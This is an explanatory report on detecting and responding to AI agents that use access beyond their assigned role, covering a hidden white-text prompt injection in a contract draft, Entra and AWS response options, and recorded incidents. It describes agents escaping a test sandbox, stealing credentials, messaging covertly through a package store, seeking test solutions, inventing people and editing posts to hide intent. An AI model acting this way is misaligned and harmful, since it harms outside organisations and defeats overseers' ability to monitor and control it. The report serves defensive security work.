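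The analyst then asks the lawyer who assigned the review whether the task was related to the billing system. The question should go through the company's ordinary messaging system, not the agent, which could be following hidden instructions. A specific question is better than an "approve" button because people tend to approve such requests without reading them.

At 03:00 the lawyer is asleep, so the lack of a reply is not evidence of an attack, but the possible loss grows while the analyst waits. Ten minutes later, the agent requests a second repository. The analyst raises the estimate to 5% and requires a person's approval for further repository reads, while contract reviews continue as normal.

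Next, the analyst searches the saved draft and finds an instruction for AI systems to collect "pricing logic", written in white text on a white background. The estimate rises only to 40%, because the agent may have ignored the instruction and read the repository for another reason. The analyst withdraws the agent's access to the code host. The agent needs a new token without that permission, since a change of settings may not affect a token it already holds. If the network records showed someone using the token from an unknown computer, the estimate might reach 80%, and the company should suspend the agent and cancel the token.

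The case could also have ended at the second step. If the lawyer had replied that a client needed an urgent licence audit, the access might have been part of the job even though nobody had opened the proper assignment. The analyst would still have needed to confirm this with the head of engineering, because a thief who controlled the lawyer's account could have given the same answer.

### Microsoft's "confirm safe" and "dismiss"

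Once an analyst has reached a verdict, the detector may learn from it. Microsoft's Entra offers several options for an agent that it has marked as risky. "Confirm compromise" raises the agent's risk to high, which can trigger a rule that blocks it. "Disable" prevents the agent from signing in. The two options for harmless cases are easier to confuse:

| Option | When to use it | Effect on similar activity |
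|---|---|---|
| Confirm safe | The alert was a false positive | Entra should stop flagging it |
| Dismiss risk | The alert was a benign true positive, or the risk no longer applies | Entra should continue to flag it |

Microsoft gives a known security test and known activity by an approved application as examples of benign true positives. An alert set off by an urgent licence audit is also a benign true positive, since the company would want another alert if the agent read repositories without an audit. The analyst should therefore choose "dismiss" rather than "confirm safe", even though the event was harmless.

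If the analyst confirms the reads as safe, even because of a false explanation, Entra may stop flagging the agent when it next opens the code host, including when a thief is using its token. For human users, Microsoft says "confirm safe" also puts the account into a learning mode, in which Entra relearns the user's habits. An attacker active during that time could poison the new baseline, a weakness of anomaly detection that Axelsson warned of in 2000.

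The figures in *SIR-Bench* suggest that such mistakes would be common, since analysts under time pressure misjudge 10% to 15% of real alerts. A company can reduce the damage by making "dismiss" the default for harmless cases and requiring a second person to approve "confirm safe". It can also keep a set of confirmed out-of-role accesses and regularly check that the detector still flags them.

According to Microsoft, a compromised agent that Entra has flagged as risky can keep its access indefinitely unless the company using the agent has set up an access policy that responds to the risk. Microsoft recommends running such a policy in report-only mode first, which resembles Noyan's observe-only mode. Entra assesses the risk whenever an agent requests a token, so an agent with a valid token may be able to continue until that token expires.

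### Isolation within minutes

Amazon Web Services recommends automatically isolating an agent within minutes when an anomaly exceeds a set severity level, because a manual process may leave the agent running for hours. In the recommended procedure, software first saves a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and unfinished operations. It then blocks all of the agent's requests by attaching a deny rule to its role. Finally, it notifies systems that depend on the agent so they can switch to a fallback.

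The order protects the evidence, since an investigator may need the agent's memory to find a hidden instruction. AWS also warns against merely stopping the agent's program, because someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions. More than one person must authorise the agent's return to work, and the company should test the whole procedure every quarter.

Not every anomaly should lead to isolation. In separate guidance, AWS recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for anything relevant to security. It warns that treating all anomalies as equally urgent causes alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore real problems. The 03:00 reads are both unusual and relevant to security, so a company has to decide in advance whether human review or immediate escalation takes priority.

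The cost threshold can help with that decision. Automatic isolation is reasonable for a strong, specific sign, such as a token in use on an unknown computer, but not for every first use of a system. If the sensitive detector could isolate agents by itself, it would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times a day. An attacker could also exploit it by sending the legal department a draft with instructions to open the code host. The agent's isolation might then stop contract review, even if no data leaked.

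A good fallback makes it easier to justify suspending an agent early. If a second agent without access to the code host can take over the reviews, a mistaken suspension might cost $500 instead of $5,000. With L at $20,000, the probability threshold above which suspending the agent is better than doing nothing falls from 20% to 2.4%.

Isolating an agent within minutes also requires detecting its out-of-role access within minutes. Microsoft says Entra's offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear, so an agent could keep reading source code for two days before anyone receives an alert. To stop such reads in progress, a company needs a faster signal, for example from the code host or from a gateway between the agent and its tools.

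## What recorded incidents show about detection

Most of the results so far come from simulations, benchmarks and exercises with volunteers. Real incidents also show what people did after an alert. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are useful, though none closely resembles the 03:00 reads. In one, thieves used an agent's stolen tokens, and the agent made no decision. In the other two, agents acted on their own during hacking tests, so they had no settled workplace role to compare their actions with.

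### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many customers gave it a token to access Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. According to Salesloft, intruders got into its code host account between March and June 2025 and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Google's threat intelligence team found that the intruders used these tokens to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

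Google's account doesn't record when anyone first noticed the thefts. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the affected customers, published dates for its own case. The thieves were active in its Salesforce system from 12 to 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of this from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, 11 days after the first access. The main export, which contained the text of support cases, took just over three minutes. The thieves then deleted the export job, but the logs survived.

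A first-use rule would have missed the thefts, because Drift used Salesforce every day. Volume looks more promising in hindsight, since a chat agent normally needs only a few records per conversation, but a newly connected agent may also copy many records during its first synchronisation. Use of the token from a network address outside Drift would be a better signal, provided the customer knows which addresses belong to Drift. Even then, only an automatic block could have interrupted a three-minute export.

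### Three alerts at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident that Hunt cited took place in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which agents must exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents left their isolated environment through flaws in an internal store of software packages, then used leaked and stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the test's solutions.

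The agents used several identities, starting with a package store credential that OpenAI had given to many test runs at once, then tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and finally Hugging Face's own production credentials. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI describes two alerts before it and one after it, but none while it was going on:

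| Date | What raised the alert | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks which network connections are open | Linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the package store after heavy use by agents | Found an unauthorised account, took the store offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
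| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests from the package store's roles | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later; found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The first alert was correct and came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders even discovered that agents were using the package store to exchange messages, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders let the run continue. One plausible reason is that a port sweep looks normal in a hacking test. If the contract-review agent had swept ports, the alert would have been much harder to dismiss, because nothing in its role profile requires scanning a network.

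The second alert shows why volume is a weak signal. Software builds can also put a heavy load on a package store, and here the load drew attention only when the store failed. By then, agents had held administrator rights there for nine days. In hindsight, the creation of new administrator accounts on 26 June was a better signal, since an agent that only downloads packages has no reason to create one. An alert for new administrator accounts would probably have caused few false alarms.

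The third alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. In the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. Detection within minutes would therefore have had limited use without an equally fast response.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It ran its automatic reviewer of tool calls on some of the recorded runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are believable, but they concern the detection of known misconduct. OpenAI gives no false positive rate for either method, so it is unclear how many legitimate runs they would have interrupted.

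*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) does not settle this, because it covers the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, before the alert on 19 July and the response to it.

OpenAI found that the 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An agent that cannot finish its task may therefore be more likely to look for another way to complete it. When ranking alerts, analysts could give more weight to an unfamiliar access if the agent had already failed several times, although agents also fail at ordinary work without doing anything improper.

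### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that a language model sorted the company's security signals and that the correlation between them revealed the compromise. The disclosure dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, the detection would have been on Saturday 11 July, in the previous week.

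The exact delay is therefore unknown, but Hugging Face must have noticed within about 58 hours of the agents first obtaining data from a production server. OpenAI's timeline dates that to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

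noze, an IT company summarising Hugging Face's later report, says several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority enough to connect them while the attack was running. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes on the website of the training organisation SANS that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. These accounts support combining signals, but they don't show how many harmless combinations would also have crossed a lower threshold.

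The number of actions stands out more in the reconstruction than it would have during the attack. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the daily count rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* calls the attack loud. The reconstruction contains only the agents' actions, but at the time these were mixed with the platform's ordinary traffic. Some also took place outside Hugging Face's systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it recovered many of the actions from the agents' own logs on an outside computer.

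The code downloads most resemble the 03:00 reads. According to OpenAI's timeline, an outside computer joined Hugging Face's private network at 22:59 UTC on 12 July and listed the source code repositories it could access. Less than two hours later, the agents downloaded four repositories through that connection. That is well below the ten in MITRE's example of bulk access, so a volume rule with that threshold could have missed the downloads.

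The sequence was more suspicious than the volume, but a new engineer might also connect an unfamiliar laptop and download several repositories on the first day. The identity used to connect could have distinguished the two cases, because according to noze, the outside computer used a network key meant for automated software builds. Those builds follow a narrow routine, so the use of their key on an unknown computer would have justified an alert. This is an inference from the published timeline, and Hugging Face does not say it used this signal.

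The contents of the logs were harder to use because the agents had encoded much of the data they sent. An ordinary search found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered. A filter for suspicious websites would also have allowed much of the traffic, because that traffic went through well-known public services.

Shared identifiers eventually connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response and had found the same outside storage account. The method is the same as joining log rows by a token identifier, except that neither company could see the other's rows.

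### AISI's agents on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in ten of these runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

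AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had not told them to avoid real people or to limit their use of that access. Their actions exceeded what AISI intended, but there was no written limit for a detector to check them against.

An agent had created the GitHub accounts involved, and later agents reused some of them. To GitHub, the accounts would have looked like new users with no history and no stated connection to AISI. After someone challenged its code, the agent also edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. An investigator relying on the visible posts would have seen the altered version, so AISI's own records of the runs were essential.

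The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's summary doesn't give the time of the first improper action, so it shows only that the alert came less than four days later.

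The alert fired because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An ordinary connection would not have triggered this rule. Tor use is a useful signal for a contract-review agent, which should never need Tor, but it is a less clear signal in a hacking exercise, where Tor can be a legitimate tool.

A rule triggered by first use of GitHub would have been too broad, because AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, many of which are on GitHub. A more precise rule would have let agents download from public sites but not create accounts, post messages or propose code changes. This would probably have caught the most serious case before the Tor alert. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to restrict internet access more closely, but it has not reported how many harmless runs these controls would interrupt.

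### Which signals would have worked

In the table below, "reported" means the signal raised an alert at the time, and "inferred" means it appears only in later accounts.

| Signal | Drift tokens | OpenAI's agents | AISI's agents | Ordinary work that could also trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar system | None, since Drift used Salesforce daily | Reported: port sweep | Reported: connection to Tor | New tools, security tests |
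| Volume | Inferred: bulk export | Reported: overloaded package store | No separate alert reported | First synchronisation, large software builds |
| Timing | Weak, since chat agents work at all hours | Weak, since tests can run overnight | Weak, for the same reason | Most overnight work |
| Sequence | Inferred: export, then deletion of the job | Inferred: new computer, then code downloads | Inferred: new accounts, then support for the same code change | Routine clean-up, an engineer's first day |
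| Declared limit | Inferred: only records needed for a current chat | Inferred: no unapproved internet access | Inferred: downloads only | Legitimate exceptions missing from the rule |

A declared limit looks strong in all three cases, partly because the right rule is easy to write after an incident. Such a rule can also be hard to apply. In OpenAI's case, some research runs had permission to use parts of the internet and others did not, so a detector had to identify which run had made a request, but the shared package store credential did not show this.

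The timing of the activity did little to trigger any of the alerts, although it may have affected the response. Much of the intrusion into Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

These cases also make detection look better than it is, because incidents that nobody notices usually go unreported. Anthropic partly corrected this picture in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that agents had entered the production systems of three organisations, according to a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The earliest case dated from April, and none of the three organisations had noticed.

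None of these reports describes an internal business agent reading another department's data, so they give no detection time for a case like the contract-review agent's, in which an agent with an assigned job uses access the company gave it. That kind of access might not involve a port sweep or cause an outage, and the only sign might be one successful read in the code host's log.
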